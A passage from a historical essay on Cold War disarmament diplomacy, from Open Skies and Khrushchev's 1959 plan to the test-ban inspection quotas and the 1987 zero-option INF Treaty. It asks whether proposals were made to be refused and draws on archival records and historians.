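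David Tal's work shows why these writers can all find support in the same records. *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma* (2001) argues that Eisenhower saw the real threat as the closed and expansionist Soviet system rather than nuclear weapons, which he considered the best guarantee against a world war. He believed that only a dramatic change in that system could make peace safe, and that the free world needed its bombs until then.

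If Tal is right, Eisenhower could sincerely want flights over Soviet territory and still have little wish for the disarmament that was supposed to follow. American delegates called Open Skies the "gateway to disarmament", but his government had not decided whether it wanted to disarm. Osgood's emphasis on propaganda fits the promise of disarmament better than it fits the flights.

Tal's *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (2008) follows the idea beyond the summit to General Lauris Norstad's proposal for limited inspection zones in Central Europe and the Arctic, which West Germany and France blocked. A proposal made only to embarrass Moscow in July 1955 would not have needed five more years of work or caused trouble with allies.

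### The handicap

By October 1956, Frye wrote, Open Skies had become "a handicap in the process of negotiation" and had given the Russians a valuable bargaining asset. He compared the United States to a man who tells the only dealer in town that he must have a particular sports car or his wife will divorce him, while the dealer doubles the price with every sentence. The American government had attached the president's prestige to aerial inspection, so Moscow could demand a great deal in return for accepting it, and it demanded the ceiling of 1.5 million men.

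Moscow's first response to Open Skies was cautious. In August 1955 Bulganin said only that the flights would not be very effective, because both countries were large enough to hide anything, and that the plan left out bases in other countries. The Americans met the second objection that month by including overseas bases. But Soviet diplomats gradually noticed that Open Skies was less popular than they had feared. In the autumn subcommittee meetings, Stassen talked about it so persistently that he sounded, in Frye's words, like "a broken record". The Russians accused him of wanting control without disarmament, and the British and French, who had to show their voters some progress towards real cuts, partly agreed. In December the General Assembly endorsed Open Skies but also asked for whatever disarmament could already be carried out with safeguards.

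Frye thought the Americans should have explained what lay beyond the gateway. They could not, because the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office disagreed about it. Moscow took advantage of the missing explanation. In November 1955 Foreign Minister Molotov said he would consider aerial photography favourably in the "final stage" of disarmament, when countries gave up their nuclear weapons. Since both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce that step, Frye regarded the condition as a refusal. The condition resembled one of Spanier and Nogee's jokers, except that Molotov had attached it to an acceptance.

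Over the next few months the two sides' stated positions moved closer. In February 1956 Bulganin dropped the word "final", and in March the Soviet Union proposed to consider aerial photography at some unspecified stage. The United States offered to cut its forces to 2.5 million men. According to the chronology held by ICAAD, Stassen had to defend both the figure and the sincerity of Open Skies to Bulganin and Khrushchev in person in April. But Washington had also persuaded Britain and France to drop the 1.5 million ceiling from their joint plan, which infuriated the Soviets. In July Andrei Gromyko called the flights "notorious" and denied that they had anything to do with disarmament, although his government had described them in March as a method of control.

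Lodge then eased the American terms. Aerial inspection no longer had to come before disarmament but could accompany it or even follow some of it, and the two countries might begin by photographing a small part of each other's territory. Frye believed that six months earlier this would have brought the Americans very close to the Soviet position. The Americans already had a refusal, so if that was all they wanted, they had no need to improve the offer.

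That same July, by Frye's account, Gromyko was willing to accept a reduction to 2.5 million men with inspectors on the ground, and the United States could have had such an agreement "if we wanted it". Frye advised against it because it would create the appearance of agreement while leaving both countries open to surprise air attack. The Army opposed any cut in its numbers. Gromyko's acceptance was less complete than the Soviet acceptance of the ceilings in May 1955, since the Americans had offered the 2.5 million figure together with aerial inspection and he accepted the figure without the aerial inspection.

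## What Soviet records show about Khrushchev's disarmament offers

On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament to the United Nations General Assembly. Within four years, all countries would abolish their armies, navies, air forces, general staffs and war ministries, along with nuclear weapons, military rockets and foreign bases. Each country would keep only a police force with light firearms for internal order. The proposal went much further than the negotiations of 1956, when the superpowers were arguing about whether their armies should have 2.5 million men or 1.5 million.

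Time reported silence in the hall and some laughter from the press gallery, and called the plan a propaganda manoeuvre. "I think he must take us for morons," an Asian delegate said. But some American officials thought Khrushchev really wanted a measure of disarmament so that he could move men and money into raising Soviet living standards.

### Inspection at the end of the road

Khrushchev told the Assembly that control was one of the main obstacles to an agreement. He proposed an international control body that all states would join, with powers that grew as disarmament progressed. He said that once disarmament was complete, states would have nothing to hide and the controllers could "display their zeal to the maximum". A Soviet delegate explained later in the session that the final system would include aerial photography, which Molotov in 1955 had also put off to the last stage.

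This made inspection easy to promise. Suppose Northland and Southland adopt such a plan and lose confidence in each other after a year. Inspectors have watched each side scrap some weapons, but nobody has searched for the rest, and Southland's closed cities are still closed. Southland would have had to grant full access only when it had no forces left to conceal. It could make that promise sincerely if it meant to finish disarming, or with little risk if it expected the process to stall.

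Khrushchev's reasons for refusing earlier inspection had some merit. He said that no state could disclose its military secrets during an arms race without harming its own security, which is close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. He also said that the governments pressing for far-reaching control would not want to accept it themselves, and some American officials later admitted that this was true of their own proposals.

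Khrushchev offered to negotiate on five partial measures if the West was not ready for complete disarmament, and he still considered the Soviet proposals of May 1955 a sound basis. Time took this as almost an admission that he did not expect anyone to adopt the main plan. Time was probably right about his expectations, but that does not mean the partial measures were a sham. They included an inspection zone in Europe and an agreement to prevent surprise attack, but also the removal of all foreign troops and bases from Europe, which the West had been refusing for years.

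The following January, the CIA (1960) noted in a study that Khrushchev's real beliefs were hard to determine because he calculated his statements on war for political effect. Six weeks earlier, he had explained his thinking to a much smaller audience.

### The note of 8 December 1959

In *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, Khrushchev (1959) told the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, that the world had received his American trip and disarmament plan well that autumn. He wrote that even "reactionary circles" could not simply reject the plan, and that those who did not want disarmament would not dare to say so. He expected them to play for time and look for arguments to delay or wreck a decision.

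He thus expected a disguised refusal, and he considered the proposal a success before any negotiations. The note contains no plan for getting the West to agree.

Khrushchev worried that the Soviet proposals would disappear into a "labyrinth" of speeches and wordsmithing in the Ten-Nation Committee, which was due to take them up early in 1960. If he had wanted only a Western refusal, the committee would have been a good place to get one. But he feared losing the Soviet "initiative" there, and did not complain that the committee would spoil the chance of a treaty.

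Khrushchev proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by a million or a million and a half men, whether or not other countries did the same. He argued that Soviet missiles could already destroy any country that attacked, so keeping a huge army as well made no sense and held back the economy. He thought the Soviet Union would benefit if the West kept its own large armies. In one English translation, *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium* (Khrushchev, 1959), he described those armies as in a sense an "ally", because they would devour their own countries' budgets.

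On this reasoning, the Soviet Union was in neither the Prisoners' Dilemma nor Deadlock, because Khrushchev thought it would be better off cutting its army whatever the West did. But this applied only to soldiers and depended on keeping the missiles, which his plan at the United Nations would have abolished.

Khrushchev wrote that the combination of powerful weapons and the world's largest army frightened even "honest people" in the West who wanted disarmament. He said they suspected a "tactical move" because Moscow kept proposing reductions but made none at home. The claim that it had made none was an exaggeration, since he had boasted to the General Assembly of cutting more than two million men in recent years. Still, he understood the charge of insincerity and wanted to answer it with action.

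This does not prove that Khrushchev wanted a treaty, because a propagandist also needs people to believe him. By Khrushchev's own argument, the soldiers were surplus and sending them home would save money, so the troop cut was not much of a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere government would find too expensive.

The note does not mention inspection. The omission is less damning because Khrushchev was writing about a cut that needed no inspectors. But less than three months earlier he had offered complete control over disarmament, and he gave his colleagues no hint that they might have to prepare for it.

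Khrushchev did describe the army he wanted in future. Some divisions would become a part-time militia whose members kept their factory jobs. In an emergency, militiamen from Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Kharkov would gather at a signal, board aircraft and be in Germany within days. "We cannot remain without an army right now and don't want to," he wrote. Perhaps he meant only until other countries disarmed too. But he also wanted to reorganise the military schools, which would be odd if he expected to close them all within four years.

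### The cut of 1960

The Presidium approved Khrushchev's proposals within a week. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CC CPSU Presidium Decision, 'About Further Steps in the Struggle for Reduction* (1959), an excerpt from the minutes of 14 December, shows that the members also put the question on the agenda of the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature. They told the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, to work out the details, taking account of the "exchange of opinions" at the meeting, but the excerpt doesn't include those opinions. They also called the commanders of the military districts to a conference four days later, chaired by Khrushchev.

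In January 1960 the Supreme Soviet announced a reduction of 1.2 million men, about a third of the armed forces. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) reports that the Supreme Soviet sent the announcement to every parliament in the world, ostensibly to encourage them to do the same.

Moscow had already announced unilateral reductions of 1.84 million men in 1955 and 1956 and another 300,000 in January 1958. According to a U.S. State Department record, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, took the 1958 announcement as a further sign that the Soviet Union did not expect serious disarmament talks soon. The 1960 cut could be read the same way, since Khrushchev had proposed it so as not to wait for a committee.

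The cut was real, and it met opposition within the Soviet military. A navy captain told Soviet diplomats in 1960 that officers in Leningrad had wept as they watched workers scrap nearly finished cruisers and destroyers. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a dispute between politicians who wanted to save money and marshals who wanted to keep their troops, and report that the reduction stopped halfway during the tensions of summer 1961.

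Khrushchev repeated to an American the argument he had made to the Presidium. On 27 July 1961 he told McCloy that he would probably not enlarge the Soviet forces in reply to President Kennedy's military build-up, because missiles and hydrogen bombs would decide a war. "Why then tear people away from their work in industry?" he asked. The consistency suggests that he believed it. He wanted a smaller army, but he could cut it without accepting inspection.

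### What Moscow told its allies

In May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapsed. On 28 May the Soviet ambassador in Prague delivered a secret memorandum about a revised disarmament plan. Moscow wanted comments within two or three days and intended to send the plan to every government in the world on 2 June. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, Václav David, forwarded the memorandum to his prime minister and recommended full support (David, 1960, *Letter, Foreign Minister Václav David to Prime Minister Viliam Široký*). His suggestions were mostly about when Prague should publish its approval.

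According to the memorandum, the new plan covered control in such detail, including the structure of the control body and the rights of on-site inspectors, because Moscow needed to defeat Western attempts to misrepresent the socialist position. Molotov had added inspection to his proposals in 1946 for much the same reason.

This is good evidence that Soviet officials wrote about inspection with an audience in mind, but it doesn't show that they were trying to get a refusal. They wanted to take away a Western talking point, and the West could have rejected a vaguer text more easily.

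The memorandum also describes changes made after Khrushchev's talks with President de Gaulle, which were meant to bring the plan closer to Western views, especially those of France. In the first stage, countries would now destroy everything that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and in the second, the weapons themselves. Soviet delegates gave the same account of French influence in public. Since Moscow also gave it in a secret paper to an ally, it was probably more than publicity, although the paper asked for the ally's public support and so was also meant to persuade.

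The U.S. State Department complained in its report on the Ten-Nation Committee that the West would have had to destroy its essential means of defence within months. The first stage would also have closed all foreign bases, but Soviet and American forces would not have been cut to 1.7 million men each until the second. For a time, the West would have had no nuclear forces or overseas bases, while the Soviet army would still have been larger than the agreed limit. Washington was therefore bound to refuse the change, although Moscow could honestly describe it as a concession to France.

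The Soviet proposals added detail on control but still limited what inspectors could check. According to the State Department, Soviet delegates would let inspectors count only the forces or installations that a government declared it was eliminating, and would not accept, even in principle, a right to look for secret ones. Bloomfield and colleagues found the same refusal to verify existing weapons in all four versions of the comprehensive disarmament plan that Moscow proposed between 1957 and 1962.

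The committee's last meeting with both sides present looks worse for Moscow than anything in the memorandum. The American delegate had gone to Washington to revise his government's plan and had told his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, that a new paper was coming. On 27 June, before he could present it, the Soviet bloc walked out. The Polish chairman called only on communist speakers and then tried to declare the conference closed.

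The Americans, who were not neutral, concluded that the bloc cared only about propaganda. Khrushchev may instead have given up on Eisenhower after the U-2 affair. Whatever the reason, the Soviet government could have waited a few days to read the paper if it still hoped to bargain that summer.

### Two memoirs on motive

In September 1960 Arkady Shevchenko, a 29-year-old Soviet disarmament specialist, crossed the Atlantic with Khrushchev on the liner Baltika to attend the UN General Assembly. He later rose high in the diplomatic service and defected to the United States. Extracts from his memoir, printed in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, describe a conversation on board in which he suggested that propaganda for general and complete disarmament could not replace real talks.

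Khrushchev replied that the campaign for complete disarmament was propaganda, and that beneath it there should be real negotiations on limited, concrete steps. He said that simply saying you favoured disarmament "pays big dividends". He grinned and conceded that he did not think either side would ever give up all its weapons. "A seductive slogan is the most powerful political instrument," he said, and the Americans only hurt themselves by fighting it.

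If Shevchenko remembered this correctly, Khrushchev did not expect either side to carry out the plan he proposed in September 1959. By this account, he expected a refusal and thought the Americans' resistance was helping him.

But Khrushchev did not need the Americans to refuse. He said they were hurting themselves needlessly, since they could have endorsed the slogan of general and complete disarmament as he did. In September 1961 they more or less did, when Zorin and Stevenson submitted a joint text that made it the goal. Neither country abolished its army as a result. Such a distant goal is safe to propose because a rival can accept it in principle without much changing, so nobody needs to add a clause that the rival will reject.

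The remark about two levels also fits the speech, which proposed both a grand plan and five partial measures. Khrushchev's cynicism about complete disarmament does not mean he was equally cynical about a nuclear test ban, which he had told the Assembly should not have to wait for the larger plan.

Shevchenko recalled the conversation about 25 years later, for Western readers, and he clearly disliked the system he had left. But not everything in his account favours the West. He remembered thinking in 1957 that the Soviet Union wanted disarmament more than the United States did, and hearing that Khrushchev was bitter when the Americans withdrew a concession at the London talks. He also quotes Gromyko as saying that "tremendous political effect" was the main objective, but Gromyko was talking about the 1958 decision to stop Soviet nuclear tests, not the 1959 plan.

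According to Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, Khrushchev dictated hundreds of hours of memoirs under virtual house arrest after his colleagues removed him in 1964. Friends and relatives smuggled many of the tapes to the West but held others back for fear of reprisals. He worked from memory and made the slips one would expect. He kept calling the mayor of Los Angeles the governor, for example, according to an editors' note in *Eisenhower and the American Tour*, a chapter in the 1974 volume of the memoirs.

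Writers on the period often cite Khrushchev's memoirs for an admission that Western inspectors would have found the Soviet Union weaker than the West believed, and that this might have tempted the West to attack. This would be a convenient claim for a retired leader, because it makes a refusal that looked like an attempt to hide Soviet strength seem like self-protection.

Khrushchev made a similar argument at the time. In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he says inspection could not come first because the Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, reassess the military balance and perhaps lose interest in disarming. The English translation is unclear about whether he thought they would find the Soviet Union weaker than they had believed, or themselves weaker. On either reading, he feared that an accurate count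 would prevent disarmament from starting.

Khrushchev had reason to worry about what inspectors would find. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that the West had a commanding lead in medium- and long-range bombers from 1956 to 1962. Moscow let the West overestimate Soviet strength, and seemed to encourage it, but inspectors would have revealed the true numbers. The secrecy also did the Soviet Union some harm, because it led the Americans to build up their forces to close bomber and missile gaps that did not exist.

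The December 1959 note does not fit this explanation well. In it, Khrushchev told his colleagues that Soviet factories were mass-producing missiles and that the country had enough of them to "literally shock the entire world". Either he believed his own boasts, in which case he had less reason to hide his forces, or he was overstating the missile force to get the Presidium to approve the army cut. The second seems more likely to me because he was a politician who knew the marshals would object, but in that case we can't assume the note was candid just because it was secret.

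### Working with and without the archives

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under contract to the American arms control agency, within months of Khrushchev's fall. They could not interview Soviet officials or read Soviet files. They compared what they could see to the tip of an iceberg and declined to say how far the Soviet position on disarmament reflected a wish for agreements and how far it was a tactic for relaxing tension.

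The records released since then show that their assessment was fairly accurate. They knew that a secret party meeting in December 1959 had approved a cut of one third, and they had noticed how often Moscow announced policy changes in public instead of in negotiations. Their weakest judgement was to rank the economic burden of defence among the marginal influences on Soviet policy, since Khrushchev returned to it repeatedly in his note. In fairness, he was using it to argue for a cut he could make alone, while they were trying to explain his interest in agreements.

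Later historians had Soviet documents but still disagree about what to emphasize. Evangelista's *Why Keep Such an Army?* (1997) takes its title from a question in the December note. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to trace how scientists, doctors and other campaigners who worked across the East-West divide affected Soviet arms policy. The passage on "honest people" shows that Khrushchev cared what such Westerners thought of him, but it does not show that they gave him the idea of cutting the army. Missiles and the budget gave him other reasons to cut it.

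Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali had access to records of Presidium meetings for *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006). They portray Khrushchev as bluffing because he was weak, and as wanting better relations with Washington so that he could spend less on arms. Sergey Radchenko, who contributed copies of the December note and the McCloy conversation to the Wilson Center's archive, puts more weight in *To Run the World* (2024) on the Soviet wish for recognition as America's equal. That wish is clear in the McCloy conversation, where Khrushchev interrupted his explanation of disarmament to demand equal rights in the United Nations, saying that his country had outgrown short trousers.

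Neither motive required the West to refuse. Khrushchev could have saved money with or without an agreement, and he would have gained more recognition from signing a treaty with the American president than from scoring points against him. Still, under either reading, he may have enjoyed the applause for his offers and been in no hurry to settle the details of inspection.

No Soviet document cited here shows anyone drafting terms so that the West would refuse them. This absence would be stronger evidence if the Soviet files were as open as the American ones. In January 1955, Gerard Smith asked whether the Defense Department wanted a plan that Moscow would find unacceptable. His question is known because an official wrote it down and the State Department later published the record. The Soviet papers cited above on the 1959 plan include no early drafts, no Foreign Ministry advice on what inspectors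 might see, and no account of what the commanders said to Khrushchev on 18 December.

An article in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* describes how the gap between what historians knew about Western and Soviet nuclear policy widened in the 1960s and 1970s, as only Western archives opened. Access remained uncertain even after the Soviet Union collapsed. *CWIHP Bulletin 10* reports that the project's director launched an effort to copy party records while they were available, for fear that the archives would close again. That fear proved premature, but a Soviet equivalent of General Loper's paper could still exist in a file that no outsider has read.

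## What happened when inspection offers were nearly or fully accepted, 1962 to 1993

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, and by April 1963 their position and the Soviet Union's differed by only four or five inspections a year. In 1987 the Soviet Union went further and accepted American inspection demands on intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons that many people in Washington had expected it to refuse. The American government then had to decide whether it could accept the terms it had proposed.

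### The yearly quota for a test ban

The dispute over a test ban was about underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. According to an internal history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year, while the Soviet Union said each country's own instruments were enough.

The American quota came from a formula that the negotiator Arthur Dean described in a letter sent to Washington as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Inspectors would inspect the sites of one in five tremors that the instruments had failed to identify. Soviet scientists had said the Soviet Union had at most 60 of these a year, which would mean twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so Washington wanted up to twenty.

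The Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection earlier in the talks but flatly rejected it in November 1961. Dean spent much of 1962 trying to get Moscow to accept the principle again, and saw no point in discussing numbers until it did. To make inspection easier for Moscow to accept, the Americans offered in August to let each country staff its own detection stations under international supervision, and to ask for far fewer stations.

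On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and accepted inspection again, offering two or three visits a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He apparently thought he was agreeing to an American idea. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), Kennedy noted Khrushchev's impression that Dean had told Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four inspections. Dean had assured Kennedy that the only number he had mentioned was between eight and ten.

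### What Dean told Kuznetsov

The two men had talked in New York that autumn. In late October, by Dean's account, Kuznetsov asked whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections, and Dean answered "emphatically no". When they met again after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev demanding a maximum of two or three, and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. To explain what "small" meant, Dean said that research on detection might allow Washington to go below twelve, but to a number nearer eight or ten than two or three. Kuznetsov replied that in that case there could be no agreement.

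Dean insisted that nobody could have misunderstood him, but he was defending himself. Kuznetsov had just told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had offered three stations and three inspections, and Dean wanted his letter in the conference record. Alex Akalovsky, a State Department official, attended the November meeting and could have contradicted Dean's account of it, but Dean mentions no witness to the October talk. Dean says he reported to Washington at the time that he had asked for eight to ten detection stations, but he does not say that his report gave a figure for inspections.

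The Soviet versions disagree with each other. Khrushchev's letter said Dean had proposed two to four inspections, while Kuznetsov later put the number at exactly three. If Dean is right, the figure of two or three came from Khrushchev. Kennedy also remembered it as one that Moscow had suggested "some time ago".

Perhaps Kuznetsov heard "a small number", assumed it meant the number his own government had in mind, and reported it to Khrushchev as an offer. Khrushchev would then have believed in December that he was accepting American terms, and would have seen Kennedy's answer as a retreat. He may instead have known that the Americans had made no such offer and hoped to embarrass them into asking for fewer inspections. The two American letters do not show which explanation is right.

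The two sides also meant different things by "inspection". Dean wanted "obligatory" visits, which an international commission could order. Kuznetsov had spoken of "invitational" ones, and the memorandum he read aloud was so hedged that Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have a clear right to visit. If they needed an invitation each time, an agreement on three inspections a year might not have led to any.

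### Four or five visits apart

Kennedy took Khrushchev's December letter as accepting the principle of inspection. He offered to agree to any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. He rejected limiting inspections to earthquake zones, because a tremor where earthquakes were rare was the most suspicious kind. He also wanted the automatic stations moved into the zones with the most earthquakes. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three stations but would not raise the number of inspections. He wrote that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had conceded two or three inspections only "for the sake of reaching agreement".

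On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain reduced their demand to seven inspections and seven automatic stations, but the Soviet Union still offered two or three inspections.

An example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose that 60 unidentified tremors occur in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test site. They have about a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and about a 74 per cent chance with seven. Either risk would worry a government that wanted to cheat. But if only one of the tremors is a secret test, the chances fall to about 5 and 12 per cent, so neither quota would have given much protection unless the inspectors had intelligence about where to look.

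Dean also objected that three visits a year would in practice mean one. He thought the inspecting side would never dare use up its last visit early in the year, and that after the first visit its officials would argue endlessly about whether to use the second.

The American demand fell from as many as twenty inspections a year to seven within months, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to be refused. A government that wanted a refusal could have stayed at twelve and cited the formula behind that number. Khrushchev's offer of three had no formula behind it. By his own account it was a political gift, so technical arguments could not change it, but he also had no technical reason to stop at three. If he was afraid of spies, four more escorted visits a year to remote earthquake country would have added little risk. He may have felt that he had already met the American demand and that the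 Americans had then raised it.

The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it required no inspectors. Moscow then withdrew its offer of two or three inspection visits, but kept calling for a complete ban without inspection. Khrushchev had made the offer to get a complete ban, which the treaty did not provide, so its withdrawal does not prove that it had been insincere.

The United States kept softening its position after the Soviet offer of two or three inspections a year no longer stood. In April 1965, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its director, William Foster, asked senior officials to consider whether the United States should accept if Moscow renewed the offer. That July his agency calculated that better instruments had made three inspections a year as useful as seven had been in 1963. Foster also proposed dropping the quota, so that a country that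 suspected a test could demand an inspection and leave the treaty if the other refused. But when the Americans offered to discuss the new science, the Soviet representative answered that the obstacles were political.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff would probably have resisted any number of inspections. In August 1965 they told the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that the Soviet Union could change the military balance with tests too small to detect. Inspections would make little difference, because nobody would ask to visit the site of a test they didn't know about. The Chiefs said they did not oppose a ban with adequate control, but on this reasoning no quota could have provided it. McNamara was more optimistic and wanted to announce that the United States would ask for less. These papers date from two years after the near-agreement, so they cannot show what the Chiefs would have done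 if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections.

### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to negotiate limits in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan announced what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) likened this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds", since the Soviet missiles existed and the American ones were still in development.

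Almost everyone involved expected Moscow to refuse. At a National Security Council meeting on 13 October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the offer, and that the Americans would be "the White Hats" whether Moscow rejected or accepted it. His remarks appear in *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation to the missile talks.

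Some officials thought a Soviet refusal would bring more than good publicity. An unsigned paper of October 1981, which Reagan's national security adviser circulated with the memorandum *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (Allen, 1981), argued that a long stalemate would be best for the new American missiles, provided that it came from Soviet rejection of an American offer that Europeans admired. European governments were wavering under huge protests, and the paper warned that they would abandon the missiles as unnecessary if the talks produced a "cosmetic" agreement that left most of the SS-20s in place. It also suggested that the zero option could make Reagan a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize "overnight".

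The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), a briefing for the agency's director, reported a general consensus, which the official paper for the meeting left out, that no conceivable agreement was both acceptable to Moscow and in the American interest. The political aims therefore came first, including convincing the public that Soviet intransigence made good agreements impossible.

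Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes later testimony from Thomas Graham of the American arms control agency, who called the zero option "a formula for stalemate" that officials adopted because they believed the Soviets would never accept it. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew at first hand that some of its designers thought they had found a proposal that "would not get a yes". Wittner also reports that Weinberger at first disliked the idea because he feared Moscow would accept it. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that people would suspect it was a propaganda exercise.

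The participants themselves describe a proposal designed to be refused, and this evidence is stronger than anything in the American papers on Open Skies. But the 1981 documents also give reasons for wanting Moscow to accept. The October paper cited Pentagon studies which found that only an agreement close to zero would reduce the Soviet threat much, because a small number of SS-20s could still destroy every important target in Western Europe. It said that a total ban would be easier to verify than a ceiling, and called zero "the right position to take" on military grounds if Moscow could be brought to agree.

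The CIA briefing also complicates the usual account of Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option. Wittner portrays Perle as untroubled by the prospect of a Soviet refusal, which would let the deployment go ahead. According to the CIA, Perle believed that the allies would eventually refuse the missiles and that the programme made little military sense. An official with those views would gladly have traded missiles he did not expect to get for the entire SS-20 force.

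When the proposal was being drafted, Weinberger wanted the ban to cover shorter-range Soviet missiles as well. The CIA warned that allies and critics would not regard this as a serious proposal. It preferred a "credible" version limited to the longer-range missiles, which would leave the United States better off militarily if Moscow accepted. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a milder offer that would settle for equal numbers above zero if necessary. Reagan chose zero for the longer-range missiles only, a position between the terms Moscow was most likely to accept and those it was most certain to refuse.

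### The walk in the woods

The zero option was first nearly tested in the summer of 1982. Nitze exceeded his authority and worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk in the woods outside Geneva. Graham recalled in an interview published by ADST, a collection of diplomats' oral histories, that the United States would have given up the Pershing II, its fast ballistic missile. It would have kept slower cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would have kept an equal number of SS-20s.

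Reagan and the Joint Chiefs were at first fairly receptive. Perle, who had been away, then persuaded Weinberger to oppose the plan, and told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver". Reagan rejected the plan in a White House directive of 15 September, *Private INF Exchange* (1982). He would not let the Soviets keep fast missiles while the Americans gave up theirs, and he thought zero was easier to verify. He ordered the private channel kept open, but neither negotiator raised the compromise again when the talks resumed.

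Like Perle, Peter Swiers of the State Department had doubts about the compromise. He told ADST that he had opposed it because nobody could check how many mobile missiles the other side had hidden. Under a total ban, seeing a single missile would prove a violation, so zero was the easiest number to verify, though also the least negotiable. Washington's rejection of the compromise doesn't show that it would have rejected its own proposal.

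The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany. By October 1984 even Nitze was pessimistic. *The Strategic Concept*, the biography's next chapter, describes him telling a colleague that month that talks were necessary more because of public opinion and the allies than because he saw any chance of agreement.

### The Soviet yes of 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the zero option in stages. In January 1986 he agreed to remove the missiles from Europe, but only as part of a larger plan. At the Reykjavik summit that October, he and Reagan agreed to keep no missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, but Gorbachev tied the deal to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, and on 22 July he agreed to give up the last 100 warheads and the shorter-range missiles.

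Soviet documents summarised by the National Security Archive (2019) show some of Gorbachev's reasons. On 25 February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union needed a major new initiative to get any agreement out of a weakened Reagan administration. He also thought it would offset the bad impression in Europe when Soviet nuclear tests resumed the next day. Gorbachev's colleagues thus made a real concession while also considering its publicity value, much as American officials had in 1981.

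In *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy* (Nogee, 1987), Joseph Nogee, who had co-written the gamesmanship thesis, called Gorbachev's February concession close to "a no-lose strategy". If Reagan refused, Moscow would appear to have called his bluff. Nogee also offered two rough tests of whether a proposal is serious: whether it is realistic, and whether the proposer also wants better relations in general. By the first test, the zero option was propaganda in 1981 and a serious proposal by 1987, though its central bargain had hardly changed. Nogee accepted this, writing that what is realistic depends on the circumstances. That is sensible, but it means the test cannot show what a proposer intended when he made the offer.

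The American government stood by its zero option in 1987, whereas in 1955 it had shelved its own proposed ceilings on armies after Moscow accepted them. Some officials looked for exceptions. The Defense Department proposed shortening the range of the Pershing IIs and giving them to West Germany, and Weinberger argued for keeping some missiles with conventional warheads. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan overruled him. Secretary of State George Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets said had a range of only 400 kilometres, and Gorbachev agreed despite his generals' complaints.

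Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because these terms favoured the Americans so heavily, their willingness to honour them is weaker evidence of good faith than it would be if the cuts had been even. Still, Reagan carried out the offer he had made six years earlier, and the treaty removed the missiles that those who devised the stalemate strategy had wanted to protect.

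### What Washington dropped from the inspection plan

Graham told ADST that when American officials first asked for on-site inspection in the missile talks, they did not think they could get it. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting, and were willing to go further.

A secret American history of the negotiations, held in CIA files, describes a more mixed Soviet response. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures in some form, but left out visits to suspect sites and inspections to check the missile numbers that each side declared at the start. In other respects it went further, asking for access to private factories and to American bases in countries that had nothing to do with the missiles. Soviet spokesmen said publicly that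 their plan was the stricter one, but their negotiators in Geneva could not explain key parts of it. By June Moscow wanted the right to visit any site, American or not, in the areas of Western Europe where the missiles were based.

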